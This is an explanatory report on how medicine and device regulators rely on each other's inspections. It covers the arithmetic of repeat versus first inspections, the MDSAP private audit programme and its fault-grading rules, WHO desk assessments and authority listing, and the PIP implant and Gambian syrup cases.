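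The European inspectors have already found eight of the ten faults in their group. If the FDA repeats their inspections, it will find 80 percent of the remaining two, or 1.6 on average. If it inspects the other plants instead, it will find eight. Moving the visits uncovers 6.4 more faults but leaves two undetected in Europe instead of 0.4.

The trade pays as long as the plants elsewhere are risky enough. If *p* is the share of European plants with a serious fault, *q* is the share elsewhere and *m* is the partner's miss rate, moving the visits finds more faults whenever

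*q* > *m* × *p*.

The FDA's own miss rate cancels out because it is the same in both places. If the other regulator has a 20 percent miss rate, plants elsewhere need to be only one-fifth as likely to have a serious fault to break even. In the example, that is 2 percent.

The calculation assumed that the two inspectors' mistakes are unrelated, which is probably too optimistic. If a company has carefully falsified its laboratory records, the fraud that fooled an Irish inspector may well fool an American one. Shared training and checklists could have a similar effect, because they lead inspectors to look in the same places.

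| If the partner missed a fault, the chance that the FDA misses it too | Chance that both miss it | Faults found by 100 repeat visits | Break-even fault rate elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (unrelated mistakes) | 4% | 1.6 | 2% |
| 60% | 12% | 0.8 | 1% |
| 100% (identical mistakes) | 20% | 0 | 0% |

Correlated mistakes therefore strengthen the case for reliance, because the second inspection added less than it seemed to. They also mean that plants inspected twice were less safe than the 4 percent figure suggests.

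The case for relying on a partner weakens if it misses more serious faults than the FDA thinks. If European inspectors missed 60 percent of serious faults and the FDA's mistakes were unrelated to theirs, 100 repeat visits would find 4.8 faults, and the break-even rate elsewhere would rise to 6 percent. An inspectorate's mistakes may also share a cause. If nobody there knows how to check a sterile filling line, it could miss the same fault at every sterile plant in the country, and a regulator that relied on all its reports would miss it too.

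A visit to India takes more effort than one to Germany, and if it takes one and a half times as much, the break-even point rises from 2 to 3 percent. Faults also differ in how much harm they do, so a second look at a large maker of injections might be worth more than a first look at a small maker of skin cream. If another competent regulator has already inspected the Indian plant, the FDA's visit there is a second look too. If the FDA has lost so many investigators that it doesn't use the saved visit to inspect another plant, the public loses the second look and gains nothing in return.

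The inspection results suggest that a first visit to a plant in China or India would usually find more serious faults than a repeat visit in Europe. In 2025, the share of inspections in the most serious class was 10.7 percent in Europe, 8 percent in China and 17.9 percent in India. If we treat these shares as rough fault rates, European inspectors would have to miss about three-quarters of serious faults before a repeat visit in Europe found more than a first visit in China. No miss rate would be high enough for a repeat visit in Europe to find more than a first visit in India. The shares are a crude substitute for true fault rates, since they depend on which plants the FDA chose and on what inspectors noticed, but the margin is wide.

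### Whether drugs became safer

*Regulating Medicines in a Globalized World* (National Academies, 2020) examined what reliance arrangements had achieved. Some had run for two decades, but the report's committee couldn't draw lessons from them because of a "dearth of data". Regulators told the committee that their agreements were useful but hadn't quantified the benefits, and most agreements didn't call for anyone to evaluate their effect on health.

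The committee recommended that regulators agree on what to measure when they set up an arrangement. Suggestions from its interviews included the number of inspections in higher-risk areas, the number of plants inspected for the first time, and how quickly regulators respond to violations. The FDA told the committee that it planned a cost-benefit analysis of the EU agreement, and Abdoo accepted that the agency needed more than operational counts.

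The FDA's later quality reports and GAO's 2024 study supply more counts, which help with the first of those measures but don't show whether drugs improved. Some of the FDA's published quality indicators do bear on that, but they are mixed. Recall events rose by 15 percent in fiscal 2024, while manufacturers' reports of contamination and sterility problems fell by 20 percent in fiscal 2025. These totals combine plants that the FDA inspected with plants where it relied on a partner, and they change with new products, new tests and how willing companies are to report problems.

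A better test would compare similar plants in the two groups and follow their recalls, defect reports and later inspection results. The FDA could also repeat a random sample of its partners' inspections to see what the partners miss. At the illustrative rates above, 20 repeat visits a year would turn up a missed serious fault only about once every three years. But most inspections find less serious faults, so the FDA would need to compare those too, which would show much sooner whether its partners notice what its own investigators do.

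## The Medical Device Single Audit Program: one audit by a recognized private body

The drug agreements let one public inspectorate use another's reports. For medical devices, the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States leave much of the routine checking to auditing organizations, mostly private companies, that they recognize under the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP). Each manufacturer chooses and pays one of these organizations. A German catheter maker that sells in all five countries can have one audit that covers all their rules, and the five regulators can read the same report.

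The five regulators form the Regulatory Authority Council, which runs the programme and which the FDA chairs until 2028. Other regulators can take part in two ways:

- **Official observers** are the EU, the United Kingdom, Singapore and the World Health Organization. They can comment on the council's plans, but the council decides.
- **Affiliate members** use the reports but have no part in decisions. Bouchra (2026), in *Medical Device Single Audit Program*, lists Argentina, Israel, Kenya, South Korea, Mexico, Taiwan, South Africa and Malaysia. They have to get the reports from the manufacturers.

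Britain and South Korea have said they want to become full members, according to *Call to manufacturers* (2026), a notice from MedTech Europe, the European device industry's trade association.

In March 2026 the programme had 7,646 active sites, according to FDA slides published with Ishibashi (2026), *Using MDSAP in reliance*. Health Canada (2026) lists 15 recognized auditing organizations. They carried out 31,426 audits in 82 countries between January 2018 and May 2025, according to DQS, one of the 15. That is about 4,200 a year.

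### Earlier attempts and the pilot

The 1998 US–EC agreement had an annex on devices as well as one on drugs. After a three-year transition, European certification bodies were to inspect device factories against American requirements, and American bodies were to inspect them against European requirements. Like the drug annex, the device annex never became a working substitute for FDA inspections.

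In 2002 Congress let the FDA accredit private organizations, called "accredited persons", to inspect makers of moderate- and high-risk devices. The FDA accredited more than a dozen, but they carried out only a handful of inspections in the first few years. GAO's 2007 review of the programme found that manufacturers had reasons not to take part. They had to pay for the inspection, whereas the FDA charged nothing for its own, and a bad result could still lead to enforcement. A company that didn't expect an FDA inspection for several years had little reason to volunteer for one.

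The regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada and the United States agreed to cooperate on MDSAP in November 2012 and ran a pilot from January 2014 to the end of 2016. Japan joined in 2015. The regulators set "proof-of-concept" criteria in advance, and in 2017 the council concluded from the results that the programme was viable, according to FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)* (2025). Medtech Insight's *More Manufacturers Sign Up For Single Audits As MDSAP Becomes Operational* reported that 158 manufacturing sites were taking part by the end of the pilot.

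Setting the criteria beforehand was good practice, but the regulators that designed the programme also judged it. A proof of concept is also a fairly weak test. It can show that private organizations can do such audits and that regulators can use the reports, but not that private auditors find as many faults as government investigators would.

The programme grew quickly after the pilot, mainly because of Canada. Health Canada already required makers of all but the lowest-risk class of devices to have a private body audit their quality systems, and in 2019 it began to accept only MDSAP audits. The number of sites rose from 793 at the end of 2017 to 4,705 two years later. Abdoo (2022), in *Remarks by Associate Commissioner Mark Abdoo at the MDSAP Forum*, named the Canadian requirement as one reason for the growth.

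The size of the programme is therefore weak evidence that manufacturers find it worthwhile. In a 2024 survey in Japan, 85 percent of respondents said MDSAP had reduced their on-site audits, but only 67.5 percent saw a cost benefit. Hardly any American manufacturers used the accredited-persons programme, which offered a similar arrangement but which Canada did not require.

### How regulators recognize an auditing organization

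The rules come from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), the regulators' voluntary group. IMDRF's *Regulatory Authority Assessment Method* (2013) is one of five main documents, which the regulators know by their numbers:

- N3 sets requirements for auditing organizations, which must also meet ISO/IEC 17021, the international standard for bodies that certify management systems.
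- N4 covers the competence and training of their staff.
- N5, the assessment method, explains how regulators check that an organization meets N3 and N4.
- N6 covers the competence of the regulators' own assessors.
- N11 explains how to grade an organization's failings and how to decide whether to grant or revoke recognition.

The general standard, ISO/IEC 17021, requires independence. It bars a certification body from selling advice on management systems, so an organization can't help the catheter maker design its quality system and then audit it. The standard does allow the manufacturer to pay for the audit.

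An organization goes through these steps:

1. **Application.** The regulators check that they have enough information to begin.
2. **Document review.** They read the organization's procedures and find out whether it understands the requirements.
3. **Head-office assessment.** They check that staff follow the procedures, that the organization has enough competent people and that it controls any outside auditors it uses. They may also visit "critical locations", which are other offices that do important work such as choosing audit teams or reviewing reports.
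4. **Authorization.** If the organization does well enough, it can start MDSAP audits.
5. **Witnessed audits.** The regulators watch it audit three manufacturers.
6. **Decision.** The assessment team leaders make a recommendation, a technical committee reviews the file, and the council endorses the decision.

Recognition lasts four years, according to the template for FDA's *Letter of Recognition* (2024). It depends on continued compliance, and the regulators can attach conditions with deadlines.

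Witnessed audits are harder to stage-manage than the observed inspections in PIC/S, because the regulators choose which audits to watch. They can consider which auditors are going, what the factory makes and whether its devices have had problems. They see the previous audit reports beforehand. During the audit they don't speak to the manufacturer or interfere with the auditors, and afterwards they check whether the audit report matches what they saw.

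The regulators return to the head office every year. Surveillance and re-recognition each include another witnessed audit, plus one for each critical location. Health Canada lists nine critical locations, so if the regulators did all of this every year, they would watch 24 of about 4,200 audits, or roughly one in 175. They can also read a sample of reports and carry out a special assessment if they have concerns, but they have to take most audits on trust.

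Regulators can end their recognition of an auditing organization that performs badly. This is a stronger sanction than the European Joint Audit Programme has, but it would be awkward to use. Each organization audits about 500 sites on average, and the manufacturers that sell in Canada would need to find another auditor quickly to keep their licences. Regulators might hesitate to impose this on manufacturers that had done nothing wrong.

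### What happens in an audit

The programme runs on a three-year cycle. The auditors examine the manufacturer's whole quality management system in the first audit, make smaller surveillance visits in each of the next two years, and then repeat the full audit.

They work through a fixed list of tasks. FDA's *MDSAP Audit Approach* (2024) has 90 of them in seven groups.

| Process | Tasks | Something auditors check |
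|---|---|---|
| Management | 11 | Whether managers review how the quality system performs |
| Marketing authorization and registration | 3 | Whether the firm has approval to sell each device |
| Measurement, analysis and improvement | 16 | How the firm investigates complaints and failures |
| Adverse events and advisory notices | 2 | Whether the firm told each regulator about injuries |
| Design and development | 17 | Whether testing showed that the device met its design requirements |
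| Production and service | 29 | Whether sterilization works reliably |
| Purchasing | 12 | How the firm chooses and monitors suppliers |

Auditors look at complaints and failures before design and production, which helps them decide what to sample from the hundreds of files a factory may have. If hospitals have reported catheters whose tips come loose, the auditors can pick that catheter's design file, the process that bonds its tip, and the file on the adhesive supplier.

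Most of the audit tasks come from ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management in device companies. The auditors then check each country's additional rules, such as how soon a firm must report an injury. Any existing ISO 13485 certificate the manufacturer has doesn't cover these national requirements.

A new FDA quality regulation took effect on 2 February 2026. It incorporates ISO 13485, according to Emergo by UL's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) Global QMS Progress* (2025). Before then, the FDA had its own quality rules, and auditors had to check factories against both those rules and ISO 13485. The new regulation keeps some American additions, for example on records and labelling. *MDSAP in 2026*, a trade guide (Chen, 2026), explains that the council revised the audit tasks to match in February 2026 but kept the seven processes.

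The FDA accepts an MDSAP report in place of an inspection, but it still doesn't accept an ordinary ISO 13485 certificate. An MDSAP report comes from an organization the FDA has helped to assess, and it contains much more than a certificate does. FDA's *Post-Audit Activities and Timeline Policy* (2022) requires auditing organizations to send the regulators the full report, a graded list of faults and the manufacturer's plan for correcting them. For the most serious faults, they must also send evidence of the corrections.

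### Grading a fault from 1 to 5

Certification bodies usually divide faults, or "nonconformities", into major and minor. The regulators wanted more detail, so MDSAP auditors grade each nonconformity from 1 to 5. The method comes from *Nonconformity Grading System for Regulatory Purposes and Information Exchange* (2012) by GHTF, the predecessor of IMDRF. MDSAP's own version is FDA's *Guidelines on the use of Quality management system* (2021), and Chen's 2026 guide describes the same scoring.

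Suppose the catheter maker switched to a new adhesive supplier without approving it, although its own procedure requires approval. The auditors add up four numbers:

- **Effect.** A fault gets 3 points if it breaks a part of ISO 13485 that directly affects the safety or performance of the device, and 1 point if the effect is indirect. Control of suppliers is direct, so the fault starts at 3.
- **Repetition.** Auditors found a fault under the same sub-clause last year, so they add 1.
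- **No procedure.** They would add 1 if the firm had no written procedure and also failed to do what the rules require. This firm has a procedure, so they add nothing.
- **Release.** The new adhesive was weak, and some faulty catheters reached hospitals, so they add 1.

The grade is 3 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 5. In general,

grade = min(5, effect + repetition + no procedure + release).

| Fault | Effect | Repetition | No procedure | Release | Grade |
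|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case above | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| The firm caught the faulty catheters before shipping | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| The firm also had no procedure for approving suppliers | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 (capped from 6) |
| The firm has no record of one management meeting | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The auditing organization must alert the regulators within five working days of the end of the audit if it finds any fault at grade 5 or more than two at grade 4. It must do the same if the auditors suspect a threat to public health or detect fraud or counterfeit products. The complete report is due within 45 days in these cases and within 90 days in all others.

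The arithmetic leaves auditors less room to be lenient than a choice between "major" and "minor" would. A manufacturer can appeal a grade but can't lower it by fixing the problem afterwards. Auditors still decide which clause a fault belongs to, and this can change the grade by two points. When several clauses fit, they must choose the one that gives the highest grade. The guidelines give the example of a firm that reported an injury to Canada and the United States but not to Australia, because its procedure left Australia out. Auditors must treat this as a failure to report, which starts at 3, rather than as a gap in the paperwork, which starts at 1.

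The repetition rule has a possible loophole. The guidelines refer to faults from "any audits" in the previous three years, but also say that the count concerns audits by the same auditing organization. If only that organization's audits count, a manufacturer could avoid the extra point by changing auditors. In the catheter case, the grade would fall from 5 to 4, and the regulators wouldn't get a rapid alert.

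The form has no overall score for the factory. Each regulator decides what the grades mean under its own law, much as the FDA does with the facts in a European drug report.

### How each regulator uses the report

The regulators share the report but have made very different commitments about what it replaces.

| Regulator | Use of the MDSAP report |
|---|---|
| Canada | Required for a licence to sell any device above the lowest risk class |
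| Brazil | Basis for the factory certificate that the two highest risk classes need |
| Australia | Part of the evidence for authorizing a device |
| Japan | Can replace an on-site audit with a remote one |
| United States | Substitute for routine FDA inspections |

Canada depends on the programme most, because a manufacturer there has no other route to a licence. Brazil still inspects factories itself, but Chen estimates that a foreign manufacturer waits two to four years for a Brazilian inspection and only two to four months for a decision based on an MDSAP report. Even if those figures are rough, the difference explains why a company might pay for the audit. In Australia, the TGA accepts MDSAP certificates and reports under *Use of market authorisation evidence from comparable overseas regulators for medical devices* (2026), with a condition about Australia's own requirements. Japan's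 regulator may waive the on-site audit, according to the trade article *FDA Audit Policy for Medical Devices*.

The FDA can take a participating factory off its list for routine inspections. It still inspects for cause and in connection with applications to approve the highest-risk devices. Makers of products that emit radiation, such as X-ray machines, also remain subject to FDA inspections under separate radiation rules.

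BSI's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)*, a 2020 brochure from an auditing organization, also excluded the FDA's follow-up visits after enforcement from the inspections an MDSAP audit could replace. The FDA can now close a warning letter, such as one sent because a manufacturer had no procedure for handling complaints, when an MDSAP report shows that the firm has corrected the problem. It can also use a report to put a firm on an import alert, which lets officials hold the firm's products at the border, or to take it off one.

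The programme is most useful to the FDA abroad. In fiscal 2025, 79 percent of the FDA's own device inspections were in the United States, while 65 percent of MDSAP audits were in other countries. About 4,000 of the programme's sites are registered with the FDA, or roughly one in seven registered device establishments. But in 2025, participating firms supplied 37 percent of the device shipments the FDA counted at the border, and 59 percent of those in the highest risk class.

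The audits also continued when government inspectors stopped travelling. Drug regulators had no comparable backup. Auditing organizations submitted 8,882 audits between March 2020 and November 2022, although 62 percent were at least partly remote. A remote audit is weaker evidence about a production line than a visit, but most of the 90 tasks involve records, which auditors can read remotely.

Regulators outside the council set their own terms. South Korea normally waives its on-site audit if a manufacturer submits an MDSAP report, and it waived 40 initial audits this way in 2025. But it sends inspectors if the report contains one fault at grade 5 or two at grade 4. Two grade 4 faults would not trigger a rapid alert under MDSAP's own rules, so Korea relies on the auditors' findings but acts on them at a lower threshold.

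The EU only observes the program. A manufacturer that sells in Europe still needs a separate European certificate, even though some auditing companies do both kinds of audit and can combine the visits. EU officials are comparing the two sets of requirements and working on a single report that would serve both.

### Paid auditors and the PIP breast implants

The obvious objection to MDSAP is that the manufacturer chooses and pays its auditor and can switch to another. An auditing organization known to be strict may lose clients to a more lenient one. Public inspectorates have conflicts of interest too, but a manufacturer in Ireland can't replace a government inspector with a more lenient one.

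Critics of private auditing often cite Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that for years filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel in its approved design. Around 300,000 women in dozens of countries received its implants. Under European law, a private certification body had to approve PIP's quality system, and the company paid the German firm TÜV Rheinland to do it. TÜV Rheinland audited PIP regularly and renewed its approval, but PIP knew when the auditors were coming, and its staff hid the industrial silicone and the records of it. In March 2010, after reports that unusual numbers of implants were rupturing, French government inspectors visited the factory and discovered the fraud.

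TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it as well, and that its job was to check the quality system rather than the implants. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certification bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records, but had to act if they saw evidence that a device might not comply. French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, and in 2021 an appeal court in Paris found that it had.

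It's hard to say how much the payment mattered. A government inspector who announced the visit and read only the records PIP offered might have missed the fraud too. But in 2000 an FDA investigator visited PIP, which already had TÜV Rheinland's approval, and found enough violations for the FDA to send a warning letter. That visit concerned implants filled with salt water, though, so we can't tell from it whether the FDA would have caught the silicone fraud.

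MDSAP has several safeguards that the European system lacked at the time:

- Five regulators jointly assess each auditing organization. In Europe, a single national authority supervised each certification body, and some were less demanding than others.
- The regulators receive every full report. PIP's regulator did not routinely see TÜV Rheinland's.
- Auditors have to follow the same tasks and grading rules, so it's easier to notice if one organization is unusually lenient.
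- Auditors who detect fraud must tell the regulators within five working days.
- A regulator can still inspect the factory itself.

These are good safeguards against an auditor who sees a problem and plays it down, but they help much less against a manufacturer that hides the problem, as PIP did. The reporting rule applies only to fraud that the auditors detect, and the regulators' copies of the reports would have contained only what PIP showed the auditors. The purchasing tasks might have helped, but only if the auditors had compared the amount of approved gel PIP bought with the number of implants it made. If they had checked only the gel supplier's file, they would have found a real supplier with real paperwork.

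Unannounced visits would be a better defence. The EU made them compulsory after the PIP case, and European certification bodies must now make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years. MDSAP is weaker on this point than the European system, which it might one day join with. It allows unannounced audits, but BSI describes them as extraordinary events outside the normal cycle and lists reliable schedules among the programme's benefits.

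The conflict of interest is sharper when a whistleblower accuses a participating manufacturer of misconduct, because the FDA can ask the firm's auditing organization to look into specific points. The FDA would then depend on a company to investigate its own client. This may be fine for a complaint about poor record-keeping, but government investigators should handle an accusation of fraud.

The FDA also has a problem supervising private reviewers outside MDSAP. It lets outside organizations review some applications to sell new devices, and in September 2026 GAO's *Medical Devices* called for stronger policies on how the FDA audits these organizations. In 2025, the MDSAP council introduced a scheme under which the auditing organizations it supervises contribute to the programme's costs. Many regulators charge the firms they oversee, but the scheme gives the council one more reason to want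 the organizations to stay in the programme.

The published figures mostly count sites and audits, so they can't be used to judge whether the auditors are strict enough. The council said in 2025 that it planned to publish more detailed performance data in 2026. The most useful numbers would be each organization's share of faults at grades 4 and 5, adjusted for the kinds of factory it audits, and the number of clients it gains or loses. If lenient organizations were growing at the expense of strict ones, the regulators would know that having clients pay their auditors was affecting the results. Reinspecting a random sample of factories would also help.

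## One-way reliance: WHO benchmarking and regulators with few inspectors

Mutual recognition suits regulators that can save each other inspection trips. A regulator with a handful of inspectors has little to offer the FDA in return, and it couldn't spare the staff to assess dozens of foreign inspectorates. It can still rely on the FDA's findings, or anyone else's, without a treaty.

A regulator in a one-way arrangement relies on others' inspections on weaker terms than the partners in the US–EU agreement. Nobody has to send it a report within 30 days or go back to a factory at its request. The inspection may also have left out the building that supplies its country, as with the European reports from India.

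### Assessing a factory from documents

A desk assessment is a document review that replaces a site visit. Under WHO's *Guidance on good practices for desk assessment of compliance* (2018), the amount of evidence a regulator needs depends on who has inspected the plant. If the regulator has a mutual recognition agreement, a current GMP certificate may be enough. Without such an agreement, it should ask for a full file if a competent authority, a PIC/S member or WHO has inspected the plant. If none of them has, the regulator should inspect the plant itself.

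Suppose a small African regulator receives an application to sell tablets from a plant in Hyderabad that British inspectors visited 18 months ago. It would ask for documents such as these:

| Document | What the regulator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Latest inspection report, with the firm's corrections | What the inspectors examined and whether the firm fixed the faults |
| List of inspections in the past three years | Whether other regulators have been there too |
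| Recalls, warning letters and similar actions in the past three years | Problems that the British visit may have missed |
| Complaints register, with one investigation of a high-risk complaint | How seriously the firm looks into complaints |
| Site master file, a description of the factory | Which buildings and equipment the firm uses |
| Batch records and the product's periodic quality review | Whether staff did the required tests and production is consistent |
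| List of reworked batches | How often production goes wrong |

For sterile products, it would also want evidence that the filling process keeps microbes out.

The manufacturer supplies most of this file and has an interest in leaving things out. WHO therefore advises regulators to check certificates on the issuing authority's website or contact the authority directly.

WHO does desk assessments itself for its prequalification programme, which checks medicines and other health products that UN agencies and other international buyers purchase. According to *Desk assessment and reliance approaches* (Refaat and Croft, 2023), the manufacturer has to list the rooms, equipment and packaging line used for each product, and state which authority inspected them and when. If British inspectors saw workshop 3 but the tablets for Africa come from workshop 7, their report is much weaker evidence about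 those tablets.

WHO allows 157 days for the assessment: 30 to decide whether a site is eligible, 30 to collect the documents, 90 to review them and 7 to reach a decision. A positive result is normally valid for three years from the inspectors' last day at the plant. In the Hyderabad case, 18 months have already passed and the assessment could take another five, so the regulator could then rely on a positive result for about 13 months.

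WHO's assessors can reach only two conclusions: the site is compliant, or it needs an on-site inspection. Several things can lead to a visit:

- No trusted authority has inspected the plant in the past three years, or in some cases five.
- The inspection didn't cover the product's building or line, or the report has too little detail.
- The manufacturer doesn't supply the documents by the deadline.
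- The documents don't show that the plant complies, for example because serious faults remain.
- The regulator has already accepted the plant on paper several times. WHO tells regulators to decide how many times in a row they will do this.

In the first half of 2023, the prequalification programme assessed 87 sites, and WHO visited 70 of them. For finished medicines and active ingredients, it made 24 visits and did seven desk assessments. WHO promotes desk assessment but still makes most of its checks in person. WHO (2020) accepted one plant after a desk assessment in Hay-on-Wye, Britain, where a well-resourced regulator was already responsible for inspections.

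If the documents aren't good enough, a regulator that can't afford to send inspectors must either refuse a medicine that patients may need or accept evidence it knows is weak.

### How WHO decides which regulators to trust

The African regulator in the example also needs a reason to trust the British inspectors. It can't audit their inspectorate itself, but WHO can assess a regulator once on behalf of all the others.

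WHO has assessed regulators in more than 150 countries since 1997, according to its *Global Benchmarking Tool for evaluation of national regulatory system of medical products* (2026), the manual for its current method. The tool covers the regulatory system as a whole and seven functions common to all medical products: approving products, monitoring side effects, checking products on the market, licensing companies, inspection, laboratory testing and overseeing clinical trials. For some products, it also covers extra functions, such as the release of each lot of vaccine.

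Assessors rate each function on a set of sub-indicators. One is whether the regulator is independent of the companies that make, distribute and sell medicines. The assessors read organization charts and documents that define each body's duties, then choose one of four ratings, from "not implemented" to "implemented".

WHO uses the results to assign each regulatory system a maturity level from 1 to 4. At level 1, only some elements of a regulatory system exist, and at level 2 the system partly performs its essential functions. Level 3, WHO's target for every country, means the system is stable, well-functioning and integrated. Level 4 adds advanced performance and continuous improvement. According to WHO's *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection* (2026), ten African countries had reached level 3 for at least some products by August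 2026: Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Tanzania and Zimbabwe.

A high level is only moderate evidence that a country's inspectors are good, because the tool mostly covers laws, resources, procedures and outputs. WHO says it doesn't generally assess staff competence directly, except when assessors observe an inspection or a field visit.

WHO is also inconsistent about whether other regulators should rely on these levels. The manual says that identifying more advanced systems should make reliance easier. But an official at WHO headquarters, interviewed for a study by WHO staff, *WHO-listed authorities (WLA) framework* (2024), said the tool was for building capacity and was never designed to support reliance in purchasing. An official in a WHO regional office found the distinction unclear.

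WHO has a second assessment for reliance, the performance evaluation, through which a regulator can become a "WHO Listed Authority". To be listed for a function, the regulator must fully meet the level 3 sub-indicators and selected ones from level 4. WHO also examines how the regulator does the work, for example by reviewing its assessments of vaccine applications or observing an inspection.

Indonesia's regulator applied for WHO listing in March 2024 and completed the evaluation in November 2025. WHO's *Performance Evaluation Report* shows that WHO observed a clinical-trial inspection but skipped its own check of GMP inspections because Indonesia belongs to PIC/S. This avoids a duplicate audit, but a country that trusts Indonesia's GMP inspections because of the listing is relying on PIC/S's audit. If the PIC/S auditors missed a weakness, WHO would have passed their error on to every country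 that uses the list.

The listing covers only vaccines, so a country shouldn't treat it as evidence about Indonesian syrups. In 2022, more than 200 Indonesian children died after taking contaminated syrups, many of them made by companies that the same regulator oversaw.

WHO (2025) listed 41 authorities from 39 countries as of 22 December 2025. That list was still the posted version in August 2026.

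| Listed | Authorities |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland |
| May 2024 | United States; the European Commission, the European Medicines Agency and the national regulators of the EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway |
| August 2025 | Canada, Japan, United Kingdom |
| December 2025 | Australia, Indonesia |

Inspection is a separate function on this list, so WHO can list a regulator for approving medicines without listing it for inspecting factories. The entries WHO (2025) published in July combine GMP inspections of factories with inspections of warehouses and clinical trials. WHO can also split these, as in Indonesia's listing, which covers factories and warehouses but not trials.

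The list replaced an older category, "stringent regulatory authorities". WHO had defined these mainly by their membership in an international body that harmonizes technical requirements for medicines, and nobody had evaluated how well they performed. Critics objected that the category was closed to new members and consisted mostly of rich countries. The new list is open to new authorities and has a defined scope for each one, but so far Indonesia is the only middle-income country on it outside the European network. India and China, which make many of the medicines that poorer countries import, are not on it.

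WHO has started a similar process for devices. In July 2026 it published an interim list of 12 device regulators that may become listed authorities after an evaluation (Eglovitch, 2026, *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators*). WHO (2026) says the regulators and buyers who rely on this list are responsible for how they use it.

### The contaminated syrups in The Gambia

In June 2022 a shipment of cough and cold syrups from Maiden Pharmaceuticals, in the Indian state of Haryana, arrived in The Gambia. At least 70 children died of kidney failure there that year. WHO reported unacceptable amounts of diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol in four of the syrups, according to Africanews' *Four Indian medicines responsible for 70 child deaths in Gambia* (2023). These toxic chemicals, used in antifreeze, typically get into syrups when a manufacturer uses a contaminated solvent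 without testing it properly.

India disputed the finding. Its government found no contamination in control samples from the same batches and cleared the company, but WHO rejected this result and renewed its alert in January 2023, as The Wire reported. An investigation by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention "strongly suggests" that contaminated imported medicines led to the illnesses. A Gambian presidential task force called the deaths a direct result of the syrups. Maiden denies responsibility.

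The task force also looked at how the syrups got into the country. Gambian law required the Medicines Control Agency to review evidence of each medicine's safety and efficacy and register the medicine before it was imported. According to *AKI Tragedy Exposed*, an investigation by the Gambian news outlet Malagen, the agency had replaced registration with "listing", which required only basic information about the supplier and the medicine. The task force found that this was illegal. In October 2022, when the agency ordered importers to register all medicines, it had registered only 905 of the more than 5,000 in circulation.

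Malagen also found that officials at the agency owned pharmacies or had business partners who did. One of the agency's drug analysts was the supervising pharmacist for the company that imported the syrups, and his signature was on the import documents. The country's competition authority had warned the health ministry about such conflicts of interest in August 2021. The agency would have struggled to meet WHO's sub-indicator on independence.

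We know much less about who had inspected the factory. Indian states license drug manufacturers. Indian regulators inspected Maiden's plant in October 2022, after the deaths, and reported that the company had lied about manufacturing and expiry dates and couldn't produce logbooks for the equipment used to make and test the syrups. They ordered it to stop production. Press accounts of the Gambian inquiries mention no earlier inspection and no certificate for the syrups, so we can't tell whether an earlier inspector had missed these faults.

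The evidence points to absent controls rather than misplaced reliance, since none of the accounts suggests that the Gambian agency consulted another regulator's findings. Still, each country loosely trusted the other to check the syrups. India's health ministry said that importing countries usually test such products themselves, according to DW's *India probes cough syrups linked to Gambia deaths*, and the Gambian agency let the syrups in without registering them.

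Following WHO's guidance on desk assessment would have exposed the gap. Because India doesn't belong to PIC/S, the Gambian agency should have visited Maiden's plant before accepting the syrups, unless WHO or another competent authority had already inspected it. One-way reliance is little help in such cases. Maiden exported the four syrups only to The Gambia, so no better-resourced regulator had a reason to check them for its own market.

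### What an export certificate attests

WHO has a certification scheme for exported medicines, whose guidelines WHO (2021) most recently revised in 2021. WHO doesn't inspect the factory or issue the certificate. The importing country asks for a certificate of pharmaceutical product, and the exporting country's regulator fills in a standard form. The form covers:

- whether the exporting country has licensed the product for sale at home and, if not, why not;
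- whether the product is actually on sale there;
- whether the regulator inspects the factory periodically, and how often;
- whether the factory meets WHO's GMP standards.

The certificate doesn't cover the quality of individual batches. A separate batch certificate can, but the manufacturer usually issues it, and a company that falsifies expiry dates may falsify test results too. Each exporting country also judges for itself whether its regulatory system is good enough to take part. The common label "WHO-GMP certified" is misleading, because in India it refers to a certificate from Indian authorities.

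A certificate for Maiden's syrups should still have prompted questions, because the company was not licensed to sell them in India. This can have an innocent explanation, such as the product being designed for a foreign market. But the Gambian agency would have learned from the certificate that it couldn't count on India having approved the syrups for Indian children. Only a laboratory test, in India or on arrival, would have detected the contamination.

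### Whether reliance leaves a regulator without skills

The main objection to one-way reliance is that a regulator which always uses others' inspections may never learn to do its own. It could then lose the ability to judge the reports it receives. An official who has never seen a tablet press may not notice that an inspector forgot to ask about cleaning it.

WHO's own advice gives this objection some support. WHO says that people who do desk assessments should have training and experience in GMP and be able to detect inconsistent information. Its own inspectors review the documents and their team lead makes the final decision, which a regulator with no inspectors would find hard to copy. This evidence is indirect, because it shows that reliance requires skill but doesn't show that regulators lose skill by relying.

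A small regulator can't inspect most foreign factories, and it has more urgent work at home. Suppose it has four inspectors who each work 40 weeks a year, and each overseas inspection takes two of them three weeks, including travel and the report. If they did nothing else, they could make 26 inspections a year. If 400 foreign factories supply the country, each would get a visit about once every 15 years.

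WHO accepts that some countries may never reach level 3 in every function. It advises them to concentrate on registering products, licensing companies such as importers and distributors, monitoring side effects and checking the market, and to rely extensively on others for the rest. The Gambian case shows why those tasks come first, since a foreign inspectorate could not have removed banned syrups from the country's clinics. Malagen describes a four-year-old girl who died on 1 January 2023 after a nurse gave her one of Maiden's syrups, two months after the government had banned them. When the agency began testing medicines in late 2022, it found two more contaminated syrups, labelled as coming from Cambodia and Pakistan.

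A regulator that relies on others won't necessarily use the time it saves in this way. The WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Progress Report Regional Strategy of Medical Products* (2025) found that 46 countries in the region can assess product quality, but only 25 regularly check all types of medical products on the market. The number of regulators at level 3 in the region rose from two in 2018 to seven in 2025, so WHO's encouragement of reliance hasn't prevented regulators from improving. But WHO also helped to train at least 673 of the region's regulatory staff between 2018 and 2024, and these figures don't separate the effect of reliance from that of training.

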